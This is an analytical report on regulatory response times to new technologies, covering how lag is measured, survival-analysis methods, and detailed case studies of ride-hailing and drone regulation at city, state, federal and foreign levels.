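# How Quickly State, Federal and Foreign Governments Respond to New Technologies

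## What response time means and how it is measured

Regulatory response time is the interval between the arrival of a new technology and a government's action on it. People commonly say that governments lag behind technology and that American states lag less than the federal government. Checking these claims requires dating arrivals and responses the same way for every technology. This report compares ride-hailing (cars that passengers summon by phone app), drones, deepfakes (fake images, video or audio of real people that AI software generates), facial recognition, cryptocurrency and general-purpose AI such as chatbots.

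### Who can make a rule

American law comes from several levels of government. City councils pass ordinances, which bind people inside the city. State legislatures pass statutes, which often differ from state to state. Congress passes statutes for the whole country. It also delegates power to federal agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration for aircraft and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for financial markets. These agencies write rules, also called regulations, that fill in the details of the statutes. Abroad, the lawmakers are mostly national governments and the European Union, whose regulations apply directly in its member states.

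Agencies also publish guidance, which news reports tend to confuse with rules. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule and take public comments before adopting it. Guidance does not require this, so it can appear much sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* divides guidance into interpretive rules, which set out how an agency reads a statute, and general statements of policy, which cover matters such as enforcement priorities. A rule made under power delegated by Congress has the force of law, but a policy statement is not binding. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

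A higher level of government can also displace the laws of a lower one. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law override conflicting state law, which is called preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer an intent to displace state law from the federal law's structure and purpose. States can similarly preempt city laws. Preemption complicates the measurement of response time because a city may act first and then lose its ordinance to a state statute a year later, and a state that has not yet acted may lose the power to do so.

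### Lag, delay and three early estimates

In *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, notes from June 2013, the writer known as Gwern distinguished regulatory delay from regulatory lag. Delay is the time a technology waits for a government to permit it, as a new drug does. Lag is the time a technology is in use before a government makes a rule for it. Software, including AI, mostly needed no permission, so Gwern expected it to show lag rather than delay.

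Gwern complained that almost nobody had compiled data on lags in government response, and made three estimates by hand. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, had gone more than five years without serious regulation, self-driving cars more than six, and computer hacking about thirty. From these, Gwern concluded that Western governments respond on roughly the timescale of political cycles.

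All three numbers depend on the dates chosen. Gwern wrote that high-frequency trading first became possible in 1998, grew rapidly from 2005 and became controversial in 2010, after the "flash crash" of 6 May, when American share prices suddenly plunged. The SEC published its first new trading halts that June, so the lag is twelve years, five years or five weeks, depending on the starting date. Gwern thought those rules did little, so he considered the lag still growing in 2013, which is why the figure is given as "more than".

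The hacking figure has a similar problem, but with its end date. The first "phreaks", who manipulated the telephone network to make free calls, appeared in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act about twenty years later, in the mid-1980s. The figure approaches thirty years only if the count continues past the Act into the 1990s, when prosecutions were still few and sentences light.

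Self-driving cars fit the definition of lag worst of all. Gwern measured the lag from the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race run by the Pentagon's research agency in which several driverless vehicles finished the course, to Nevada's 2011 law. But Google had asked for that law, which required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing. Driverless cars were also not yet for sale in 2011, so Nevada acted early if lag is counted from the day the public could first use one.

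### Where the clock starts and stops

Invention is the most natural start date for measuring response time, but it is probably the worst. A reader of Gwern's notes pointed out that 23 years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and the federal Air Commerce Act of 1926, but for much of that time there was little flying to regulate. Release, the day the public can first buy or use the technology, is easier to date and marks the point from which strangers can be hurt. Mass adoption is closer to when the problem becomes large, but it requires choosing a threshold, and the sales data are often missing. The fourth option is alarm, the first widely reported harm or legal dispute, on the theory that legislators act on scandals. Another reader wanted to date drones from their first major military use, or from the first year a civilian could buy one for under $3,000 and turn it into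 a weapon, neither of which fits these categories.

Measuring response time also requires choosing an end date. Introducing a bill imposes no legal duties, and legislators introduce far more bills than they pass. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) cites a tracker with more than 150 federal AI bills from a single two-year Congress. Adoption, when a legislature passes a law or an agency issues a final rule, is a firmer endpoint, but the duties may not start until the effective date, months or years later. First enforcement comes later still, and may never happen if everyone complies.

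How response time is defined and measured matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that a state writes one statute for delivery robots and another for a toy that copies voices.

| | On sale | First reported harm | Statute in force | Months from release | Months from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | January 2015 | January 2020 | January 2021 | 72 | 12 |
| Voice-copying toy | January 2018 | July 2018 | January 2021 | 36 | 30 |

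The state responded to the toy twice as fast as to the robot when measured from release, but more than twice as fast to the robot when measured from alarm. A city adopted its own robot ordinance in June 2020, five months before the state adopted its statute in November, but the ordinance took effect in June 2021, five months after the statute did.

No single starting date is adequate, so each case below measures response time in months from two dates. The release date is when the public could first buy or use the technology, and the alarm date is when the first harm or legal dispute became widely known. Both measurements end on the effective date of the first binding rule, meaning the first statute, regulation or ordinance that imposes enforceable duties specific to the technology. Cities, states, federal agencies, Congress and foreign governments each have their own end date. If a law takes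 effect in stages, the earliest stage that binds anyone counts. Bills, voluntary frameworks and guidance do not count as binding rules.

Governments can also act without a new rule, by bringing a prosecution or issuing an order under existing powers. These actions are dated separately, and both clocks keep running. Response time can be negative if a legislature acts before the technology goes on sale. For the states, the two main figures are the response times of the first state to act and the median state, which is the 25th or 26th of the fifty.

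### Noticing, deciding and delivering

A total in months doesn't show which stage of a government's response was slow. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) divides response time into three parts. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see a technology's spread and effects. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from measurable harm to the arrival of help for the people harmed. The paper is about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, but these categories apply to other technologies too.

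Liu's warehouse example illustrates the first part. Robots take over carrying goods while workers go on picking, packing and checking. Nobody loses a job, so employment statistics don't reflect the change in the work or in the demand for labour. Counting robots does not help much either. Official figures put manufacturing at 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees worldwide in 2024, but that doesn't show which tasks moved from people to machines.

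In Liu's measure, response time ends when a government changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates funded support or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. The test for a first binding rule is narrower because opening a review does not oblige anyone to change anything, so the same episode can look faster on Liu's measure.

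The months between release and alarm approximate how long officials take to notice a problem, and the months between alarm and the effective date approximate how long they take to decide what to do. The match is loose because officials sometimes know of a problem long before the newspapers do. Both clocks leave out most of the delivery time, since a rule can be in force for years before any agency has the staff to apply it.

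### Cases that have not finished

At any given moment many technologies have no specific rule at all. These unfinished cases are easy to leave out of an average, and leaving them out biases it. The Governance Lag Index, a dataset of AI safety problems, shows how badly. Failure-First, a small project that publishes the index itself, recorded four dates for each problem: its first public documentation, the first non-binding framework to acknowledge it, the enactment of a binding law, and the point at which some authority could enforce that law. Wedd (2026), in *Quantifying the Governance Lag*, the project's working paper, gives the formula:

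GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact)

The middle terms cancel, so the index is the time from documentation to enforcement, T_enforce − T_doc. Of 90 events between 2013 and early 2026, nine had reached enforcement, with a median time of 2,032 days, or about five and a half years. Times ranged from 65 days, for a Waymo driverless car's near miss with a school bus that led to a recall, to 3,008 days, for racial bias in COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending.

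Those figures are weak evidence. Wedd describes the index as a proposed metric that still needs validation, and the project uses the research to sell commercial services. When the dataset held ten events, Failure-First set a minimum of thirty fully dated events for its next serious analysis, and nine is well short of that. A later Failure-First post, with 133 entries, lists only one fully computable case instead of nine. It also gives February 2026 as the date of the European Union's first AI prohibitions, while the earlier post gives February 2025.

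The project's comparison with other industries is even weaker. It compares its AI figure of 2,032 days with the one to three years that a new aircraft type takes to win approval. The aircraft figure measures regulatory delay, because the aircraft is waiting for permission, while the AI figure measures lag. Wedd's paper instead cites the four and a half months between the first Boeing 737 MAX crash and the worldwide grounding, but that period starts with a fatal accident, whereas the AI period starts with a published paper.

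Even in a flawless dataset, leaving out the 81 unfinished events would bias the median. A problem that researchers documented in early 2024 counts as finished by early 2026 only if its lag was under about two years. If its true lag is six years, it is still unfinished and the median excludes it. The finished group therefore over-represents quick responses, and its median understates the wait.

Statisticians met this problem in medicine, where some patients are still alive when a study ends, and they call the solution survival analysis. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as anyone observed it. Take five technologies in one state. Three received a rule, after 10, 20 and 30 months. Two have none, one after 25 months on sale and the other after 40. The median of the three finished cases is 20 months. The estimator works along the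 timeline instead:

- At month 10, one of five technologies receives a rule, which leaves 80% without one.
- At month 20, one of the remaining four does. Three quarters of 80% is 60%.
- At month 25, one technology's record ends without a rule, so it drops out of the count.
- At month 30, one of the remaining two receives a rule, and the share without one falls to 30%.

The share first drops below half at month 30, so the estimated median is 30 months rather than 20.

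Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, tested the Kaplan–Meier method on 1,000 simulated cases with a true median of 25. The method estimated the median at 25.09, while leaving out the unfinished cases gave 22.06.

Counting only the governments that have finished responding can make response times look much shorter. American states test newborns' blood for rare diseases, and a federal list recommends which diseases to include. In *Implementing Statewide Newborn Screening for New Disorders*, Kellar-Guenther, McKasson and colleagues (2020) estimated how long states took to add Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder. The eleven states that had finished took a median of 28 months from their first preparatory step. Including states still at work raised the estimate to 75 months (95% confidence interval 45 to 99). For another disorder,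 MPS I, the estimate rose from 28 to 66 months. These figures leave out states that had not begun preparing, so they probably understate the response time for the country as a whole.

Researchers who study state policy already use these techniques, often calling them event history analysis. *Tobacco policy coverage in California jurisdictions* uses one to measure how many months each jurisdiction took to enact a smoking policy, and it keeps jurisdictions that had not enacted one in the analysis. Studies of when states adopt laws often find an S-shaped curve. *Following the Science?*, a study of governors' COVID-19 stay-at-home orders, describes this curve as a few states acting early, many following in quick succession, and a handful acting late. When adoption follows this pattern, the date the first state acts is a poor guide to when the median state does.

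The median lag is simpler to calculate for a single technology across the fifty states, because every state has the same release date and the same final day of observation. The states can be ranked by lag, with those that have not acted placed last, and the median is the lag of the 25th or 26th state. If fewer than 25 have acted, the median is known only to exceed the time elapsed since release.

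Preemption also complicates the measurement. Counting a state as unfinished assumes that it could still pass a law. If Congress bars states from legislating on a subject, the remaining states cannot, just as a patient who dies can no longer relapse. Treating such cases as unfinished distorts the result. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of transplant patients in which that mistake put the five-year probability of relapse at 0.515 instead of the correct 0.316.

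### Whether "lag" means anything

Some lawyers think that measuring response time rests on a confusion. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses wrote that people who complain that law fails to "keep up" with technology rarely define what they mean. All conduct involving a new technology is subject to law from the first day. Killing someone with a newly designed device is murder, and drivers of the latest model of car must obey the ordinary rules of the road. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she criticised the image of a race, which treats law and technology as if each were at a measurable stage of progress. She also retold Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

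Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that new technology causes into four kinds: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how old rules apply, old rules that cover too much or too little, and old rules whose justification no longer holds. Courts handle many of these problems. In 1955, for example, an English court decided that acceptance of a contract by telex followed the rule for telephone calls rather than the rule for letters, and no legislation was needed.

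Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, takes the argument further and applies it to AI. He argues that existing fraud, injury and contract law can already handle chatbots and deepfakes, and that hurried statutes mostly protect established companies and lock early designs into law. On that view, a long lag may be desirable.

The definitions above meet part of this objection. A lag here is the time to the first rule specific to the technology, which doesn't imply that people could do as they liked before then. The report dates the use of existing law separately, so readers can see when a prosecutor or agency first applied older law to the same conduct. It also does not treat a short lag as good in itself. Two weaknesses remain. The measure leaves out court decisions like the telex case, so places that rely on judges will look slower than they are. The sample is also skewed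 towards technologies that alarmed people, and omits ones like the electric can opener, which Bennett Moses notes required no change in the law.

Dickinson's confidence in existing law is not always justified, and one of Bennett Moses's own cases shows why a new rule should be dated separately. In 1995 the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination stated in its compliance manual that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected healthy people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The Supreme Court later read the Act as covering present but not potential disabilities, which seemed to reject the agency's view. Congress passed a statute against genetic discrimination in 2008. Measuring response time only to the 1995 manual would count thirteen years of protection that workers may never have had.

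## Ride-hailing: cities and states first, and almost no federal rule

Before ride-hailing, American cities generally licensed taxis and state commissions often licensed limousines. Uber's first service mostly fitted that arrangement, because it let people summon a professionally licensed limousine with a phone app. It opened in San Francisco in July 2010 (Kim and Suh, 2021, *Spreading the sharing economy*). *Regulation of Transportation Network Companies* (Calder, Maidt and colleagues, 2019), a guide for Washington State's legislators, gives March 2009 as the launch date, but that is closer to the company's founding than to its first public ride.

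The bigger change came in 2012, when Lyft began matching passengers with people driving their own cars. SideCar had a similar service by that autumn, and Uber followed with UberX. These drivers had no taxi permits, and their ordinary car insurance usually excluded driving for pay.

The first legal dispute came before the use of private drivers. In October 2010 San Francisco's transit agency and the state utilities commission ordered UberCab, as Uber was then called, to stop operating. The evidence for the date is slight and comes from an online petition, mikerowan's *Let UberCab be Uber*, which linked to a 24 October post on the company's blog.

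### California's utilities commission

In California, cities and counties regulate taxis, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates limousines and other cars that passengers book in advance. On 14 November 2012 the commission used those older powers to fine Lyft, SideCar and Uber $20,000 each. The violations included having no proof of liability insurance on file and failing to test drivers for drugs and alcohol before hiring them (CPUC, 2012).

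Five weeks later the commission opened a proceeding to write new rules. In 2013 its enforcement staff settled with all three companies and let them keep operating while the proceeding continued. Uber argued that it was not a passenger carrier and that state regulation would conflict with federal policy on internet services. SideCar called itself a technology platform. Taxi companies and San Francisco's transit agency replied that the companies were carrying passengers for money, whatever software they used.

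The commissioners sided with the taxi companies on that point but did not apply the old rules to the newcomers. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), adopted on 19 September 2013, created a new legal category, the transportation network company, for any business that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles. Most state laws have used the term since. CPUC's 28 rules included requirements for a state licence, criminal background checks on drivers, a 19-point inspection of each car and insurance of at least $1 million per incident (CPUC, 2013).

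These were the first state rules for ride-hailing, and they came 38 months after Uber's launch. That figure overstates the commission's delay, because the rules mainly dealt with private drivers, who had been on the road for 20 months at most. The commission wrote the rules in nine months because it already had power over passenger carriers and did not have to wait for a statute.

In *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), Uber welcomed the draft rules and noted that its limousine business could continue unchanged. But in June 2013 the Los Angeles taxicab administrator sent cease-and-desist letters to all three companies, which the state had already authorised, according to Auto Rental News' *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order* (2013).

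### Colorado's statute and the Texas cities

Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Transportation Network Companies* (2018) describes Colorado as the first state to enact a ride-hailing law, in June 2014, while Calder and colleagues say California was first. Both are right, because California was the first to regulate ride-hailing, through its commission, and Colorado was the first to pass a statute. Rosebrook's Michigan State University doctoral dissertation, *Uber Politics* (2019), dates the companies' arrival in Colorado to September 2013. If so, the legislature took nine months to act, about as long as California's commission had.

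Cities had the most direct reason to act, because the traffic and the angry taxi drivers were on their streets, but many were slow. Rosebrook describes Atlanta, where a city committee was already rewriting the taxi rules when Uber arrived in mid-2012. The city's consultants wrote a report on the taxi industry that did not discuss ride-hailing. Atlanta still had not adopted new rules for taxis or ride-hailing when Georgia passed a state law in 2015.

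Other cities did write their own rules. Seattle passed an ordinance in 2014, and Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation* counts 20 Texas cities that approved rules between 2014 and 2016. Austin's 2015 ordinance required fingerprint-based background checks for drivers, banned pickups in some areas and made the companies file reports. Uber and Lyft funded a ballot measure to weaken it. Voters rejected the measure in May 2016, and both companies left Austin that month (Insurance Journal, 2017).

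A year later, the Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the regulation of transportation network companies*, or House Bill 100, made ride-hailing regulation an exclusive power of the state and voided every local ordinance on it. Only airports and cruise terminals kept some power to set their own rules. Drivers still had to pass a criminal check, but the check used a commercial database instead of fingerprints.

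The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 35 on 20 April 2017 and the Senate by 21 to 9 on 17 May. Both votes had the support of at least two thirds of the members, so the law took effect as soon as Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 29 May, instead of in September. The Office of the Texas Governor, in *Governor Abbott Signs Bill Ending Local Regulations Of Transportation Network Companies* (2017), presented the law as the end of a patchwork of local regulations. The earliest Texas ordinances had lasted about three years.

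### Forty-nine states in about four years

Rosebrook collected every state law on ride-hailing and short-term rentals from 2009 to 2018. By her count, two states passed their first ride-hailing law in 2014, 26 in 2015, 14 in 2016, six in 2017 and one, Vermont, in 2018. The 25th and 26th states therefore acted in 2015, 54 to 65 months after Uber's launch and no more than 18 months after Colorado did.

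She writes that over half the states had nearly identical laws within 18 months of the first one, and that all but eight had acted within 36 months. States moved faster than the second figure suggests. Her table shows that 42 states had acted by the end of 2016, only 30 months after Colorado's law, and Texas A&M counted 48 by the 36th month.

Published counts of the states with ride-hailing laws disagree. Texas A&M counted 48 as of June 2017. The Colorado staff brief of November 2018 says that 49 other states had followed Colorado, which would make all fifty. But Rosebrook excludes Oregon, as do Calder and colleagues, and two competing bills were still before the legislature there in 2019. The correct figure for the end of 2018 is therefore 49.

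Four of these laws, those of Hawaii, Louisiana, Minnesota and Washington, covered only insurance, according to Calder and colleagues. Rosebrook's table lists Texas under 2015, two years before House Bill 100, and that bill refers to insurance requirements already in law. So a state's first law can come well before the one that settled who could drive or what a city could demand.

Rosebrook also tested some common explanations for why certain states acted earlier. Her main models estimate the chance that a state passed a law in a given year from its union membership, party control, the powers of its cities, company lobbying and whether its largest city already had rules. Of these, only union membership mattered. In a state where 6.8% of workers belonged to unions, the predicted chance was 6% in 2014 and later rose to 93%. Where one worker in five belonged to a union, it rose from 0.6% to 57%.

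Even the union effect was no longer statistically significant when Rosebrook reran the analysis with event-history models. She put those models in an appendix because so many states acted in the same year that there was little variation in timing to analyze. Neither party control nor a big city's rules predicted when a state would act, which counts against the popular story that Republican legislatures passed these laws to overrule Democratic cities. Colorado's Democratic governor, for example, championed that state's law.

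### How the companies got their laws

Uber and Lyft had good reasons to prefer dealing with state governments over cities. More than 100 municipal governments had banned or suspended ride-hailing, according to *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024). The companies also wanted things that were mostly up to the states. Rosebrook lists three: moving insurance risk to drivers, avoiding classification as transport companies, and keeping drivers as independent contractors instead of employees.

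In October 2014 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group that circulates model laws among mostly conservative state legislators, sent one of its task forces a draft act on ride-hailing. The draft defined ride-hailing companies as technology businesses and exempted them from the rules for common carriers, firms that transport the public. It required $1 million of liability insurance whenever a passenger was in the car, but either the company or the driver could buy it.

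Few states copied the draft word for word, but Rosebrook found that the insurance provisions in all 49 laws were very close to it, down to the dollar amounts. Forty-two states kept the companies out of common-carrier regulation. The draft may have borrowed its wording from Colorado, which passed its law four months before ALEC circulated the draft.

A deal with the insurance industry helped produce the rush of state laws in 2015. Drivers' personal policies generally did not cover commercial driving, and insurers did not want to pay for accidents on ride-hailing trips. That spring, the ride-hailing companies and the major insurers agreed to divide coverage into three periods. The driver's own policy applied with the app off, a modest commercial policy applied while the driver waited for a request, and $1 million in coverage applied from acceptance to drop-off. Legislators could now pass a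 bill that two powerful industries supported. The bills also went to insurance committees, which debated policy limits rather than the powers of cities.

The clearest account of the lobbying comes from opponents of the companies. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) was written for the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families, two groups that campaign for workers. It counts 41 states whose laws took away some or all of the cities' power over ride-hailing. Rosebrook, who has no such stake, counted 38 that did so explicitly. The labour groups' number looks sound, because the difference is small and they also included states that preempted cities by implication.

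Borkholder and colleagues also reported that Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016. They concluded from emails between legislators and the companies that Uber had written or co-written the original bills in Ohio and Oregon. But Oregon was the only state that never passed a law in these years.

Wen measured how much of the companies' text ended up in law. She compared 86 state laws from 2015 to 2019 with the model bill, using software that scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.68, which is hard to interpret without a benchmark because any two ride-hailing laws will share much of their vocabulary.

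Her comparisons between states are more useful. States with more company lobbyists copied more closely, but mainly where legislators had few other sources of information. Going from an average number of lobbyists to a very large one raised the predicted similarity by 294% in states without a public hearing and by 9% in states with one. A similarity score cannot exceed 1, so the 294% increase must start from a very low prediction, but the gap is still wide. Full-time legislatures with large staffs copied less, and so did states with more local press coverage. Taxi company lobbyists made only a small difference.

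Wen studied copying, not speed, but the two probably went together. A legislature saves months by adopting an agreed text and skipping the hearings, and the companies got most of what they asked for under those conditions.

Because of state preemption, hundreds of cities had no power to collect trip data or fees from ride-hailing companies, a drawback that became clear only later. Illinois let Chicago regulate ride-hailing, and the city made the companies hand over trip data. Rosebrook reports that the data showed 102.5 million trips in 2018 and growing congestion in areas that were already crowded. The mayor responded by proposing a $3 fee on solo trips downtown.

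### Why home rentals went more slowly

Short-term rentals through Airbnb spread in the same years as ride-hailing, often in the same cities, and Airbnb also tended to open without asking permission. But only 22 states had passed laws on short-term rentals by the end of 2018, seven years after Florida's first. Those laws varied, and only nine limited what cities could do.

Rosebrook explains the difference by what she calls functional fit, meaning that once people agree on what kind of issue a new issue is, it goes to the level of government that already handles that kind. The companies and insurers defined ride-hailing as a gap in car insurance, and American states regulate insurance. Rentals looked like a question of how people use houses, which states mostly leave to city zoning. Once a state had arranged to collect its lodging taxes from Airbnb, it had little reason to go further.

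In 2015, Georgia's legislature passed a ride-hailing law, while its House set up a committee to study rentals. The committee heard from hotels, landlords, cities and Airbnb, and recommended leaving rentals to local governments. A second committee in 2018 also favoured leaving most of the rules to local governments.

Functional fit is a plausible explanation, but two cases are a weak test of it. Cities license taxis, so ride-hailing would have suited them too. Its regulation went to the states partly because Uber pushed for that from the beginning, whereas Airbnb fought fewer public battles and negotiated tax agreements instead. Company strategy might explain much of the difference.

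The strongest evidence for Rosebrook's view is that rentals also had model bills. ALEC approved one, and the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote another. Only Arizona and Idaho adopted Goldwater's text, with small changes. Model bills worked much better when they concerned something states already regulated.

### Washington and governments abroad

The federal government left ride-hailing almost entirely to the states. Federal law came up in the California proceeding only when Uber argued that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 exempted it from regulation, and the commission rejected that argument. The best-known act of Congress on ride-hailing is Sami's Law, named after Samantha Josephson, a student who was killed after getting into a car she mistook for her Uber. It requires Congress's audit office to study assaults on passengers and drivers, but it puts no duty on the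 companies, so it does not count as a binding rule.

The near absence of federal rules isn't good evidence that Washington is slow, though. Cities and states already regulated taxis, and states regulated insurance, so members of Congress could reasonably see ride-hailing as someone else's job. On Rosebrook's reasoning, one would expect Washington to do little here however fast it worked.

Uber's expansion abroad began with Paris in 2011, and each country's response time has to be measured from the date Uber arrived there. Kim and Suh found that Uber operated in 85 of 187 countries by 2017. Uber was more likely to enter countries with a strong rule of law and predictable regulation, so a comparison of foreign response times covers only countries the company chose to enter. The Philippines and China wrote national rules, while the European Union's Court of Justice classed Uber's service as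 transport, which left the rules to each member state.

The table below measures time from both Uber's opening in July 2010 (release) and the first order to stop in October 2010 (alarm). Where only the year of a law is certain, it gives a range.

| Level | First binding rule | In force | Months from release | Months from alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Ordinances in Seattle and the first Texas cities | 2014 | 42–53 | 39–50 |
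| First state | California commission's rules | September 2013 | 38 | 35 |
| First state statute | Colorado | June 2014 | 47 | 44 |
| Median state | 25th and 26th statutes | 2015 (year passed) | 54–65 | 51–62 |
| Federal agencies | None | – | More than 190 | More than 190 |
| Congress | None | – | More than 190 | More than 190 |

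## Drones: a federal monopoly on airspace and a missed deadline

Uber put cars on the road before governments responded, but drone companies could not do the same because the federal government alone controls flight safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated every commercial drone flight as illegal unless it had approved the operator. In 2012 a farmer could buy a small drone and fly it for fun, but could not pay someone to survey crops with it. Much of the wait for drone rules was therefore regulatory delay, and the rule that ended the wait mainly permitted commercial flights that had been illegal.

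### Why a business needed permission

The ban came from laws written for aeroplanes. Federal statute counts any device designed to fly as an aircraft, and aircraft need registration, an airworthiness certificate and a certified pilot. The FAA conceded in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) that these requirements suited drones badly. Someone flying a drone for pay needed the same commercial certificate as an aeroplane pilot, which takes at least 250 hours of flight time. Much of that training was irrelevant to drones, and it didn't cover problems specific to them, such as losing the radio link.

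Since 1968, a regulation has required pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft. The FAA read this as requiring a pilot on board who looks out of the window, so no drone could comply.

One operator challenged the ban after the FAA issued a penalty against him in June 2013 for flying a drone commercially and recklessly. An administrative law judge found that his drone was a model aircraft and that no binding FAA regulation covered it, according to *FAA Faces Significant Barriers to Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. The FAA appealed, and in November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board ruled unanimously that a drone is an aircraft. Until then it was uncertain whether the ban would hold. The delay mainly affected firms that obeyed the law, because some companies ignored the ban. In 2015 the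 FAA proposed a $1.9 million penalty against one company that did, SkyPan International.

### The 2012 act and the small-drone rule

Congress had already tried to hurry the FAA in February 2012, when it ordered the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to plan for the safe integration of civil drones into American airspace by 30 September 2015. The plan was due to Congress by February 2013. A final rule for small drones, those under 55 pounds, was due by August 2014, along with a proposal covering the rest of the plan. The final version of that proposal was due by December 2015, more than two months after the deadline for integration itself.

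In June 2014 the Inspector General reported that the FAA would miss its August 2014 and September 2015 deadlines. The agency had completed nine of the act's 17 drone provisions, most of them late. Drones could not yet detect and avoid other aircraft by themselves, and they sometimes lost contact with their operators. In August 2010 a software fault cut the Navy's contact with an unmanned helicopter, which flew into restricted airspace around Washington. An advisory committee had worked for more than nine years without agreeing on performance standards. The Inspector General also criticised the FAA's management for giving regional inspectors no clear guidance on authorising drone flights.

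Most of these problems concerned larger drones flying among other aircraft. They are a weaker excuse for missing the small-drone deadline, because that rule covered only low flights within sight of a pilot or observer. Adweek reported that FAA officials told the auditors privacy concerns were the main cause of the small-drone rule's latest delay. In December 2014, the assistant inspector general responsible for the audit told Congress that the FAA still needed to speed up the rule (Hampton 2014).

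The FAA proposed the small-drone rule on 23 February 2015 and received more than 4,600 comments. It published the final version, known as Part 107, on 28 June 2016, 22 months after the deadline, and the rule took effect on 29 August. The FAA took 36 of the 54 months between the act and that date to publish its proposal.

Part 107 replaced the aeroplane requirements with a knowledge test, at a total cost of about $150 per pilot. Pilots had to be at least 16, and drones needed no airworthiness certificate. Drones had to stay within the pilot's or an observer's sight, generally below 400 feet, in daylight or twilight, and away from people not involved in the flight. Operators could apply for waivers of these limits.

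Under the 2012 act, the department could clear low-risk drones to fly before it finished Part 107, and it issued thousands of exemptions for flights much like those the rule later allowed. The FAA estimated that Part 107 would bring net benefits of $733 million to $9.0 billion over five years. If those benefits were spread evenly, the 22-month delay would have cost roughly $270 million to $3.3 billion. The true cost was probably lower, since exemption holders were already flying and the benefits would have started small.

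### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 addressed the see-and-avoid problem by keeping drones close to someone who could watch for other aircraft. Long pipeline inspections and most delivery routes require drones to fly farther away, and ten years later the FAA was still approving such flights individually. *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency cleared Skyways to fly a drone from a Shell site in Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf.

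In 2024 Congress set the FAA two more deadlines. The agency had until September 2024, four months, to propose a general rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, called Part 108, and 16 months after the proposal to finish it. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, about eleven months late, which pushed the deadline for the final rule from January 2026 to 7 December 2026. On 3 December the FAA had still not issued the final rule, which had been under White House review since 10 July (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

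Part 108 is harder than Part 107 because it changes what other pilots must do. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026. Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

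Full integration, due in September 2015, has not happened either. The FAA's web page *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes the agency as still working towards it.

### Registration in nine weeks

Hobbyists needed no permission, so their case is closer to ride-hailing. The 2012 act also barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft flown for recreation, as long as their owners followed the safety guidelines of a national hobby organisation.

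Consumer drones then spread much faster than officials had expected. In mid-2014 the FAA forecast about 7,500 active drones nationwide within five years, a figure that almost certainly excluded hobby aircraft. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) estimated that 200,000 small drones were flown as model aircraft in 2014 and projected sales of 1.6 million more in 2015, about half in the last three months. The agency received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014 and more than twice as many in 2015. The Forest Service counted 13 wildfires in 2015 in which suspected drones interfered with firefighting aircraft, up from four in 2014.

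On 19 October 2015 the government declared that the existing law on registering aircraft covered hobby drones. The FAA published a rule on 16 December, and it took effect on 21 December, nine weeks after the declaration and in time for Christmas. Owners of drones weighing more than 250 grams had to register online for $5. The agency skipped the usual public comment period, arguing that the number of drones was growing too fast to allow time for it.

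The FAA could move this quickly because it relied on a power it already had, as California's utilities commission did with ride-hailing. But that power was less secure than it appeared. On 24 December a hobbyist petitioned a federal appeals court in *Taylor v FAA* (2015) to strike the rule down because Congress had forbidden new rules for model aircraft. The court agreed in the case now called *Taylor v. Huerta*, and hobbyists no longer had to register until Congress restored the requirement by statute.

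Registration helps only if someone can read a drone's number. Congress therefore called for remote identification standards in a 2016 act. The FAA later required most registered drones to broadcast their identity and position while flying.

### The states and police drones

State legislatures passed their first drone laws more than three years before the FAA finished Part 107. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which lobbied for many of the bills, counted about 96 drone bills in 43 states in 2013, most of them about privacy. That was the first full legislative session since the 2012 act, which had ordered the FAA to open the airspace to drones and make it easier for police to get approval to fly them.

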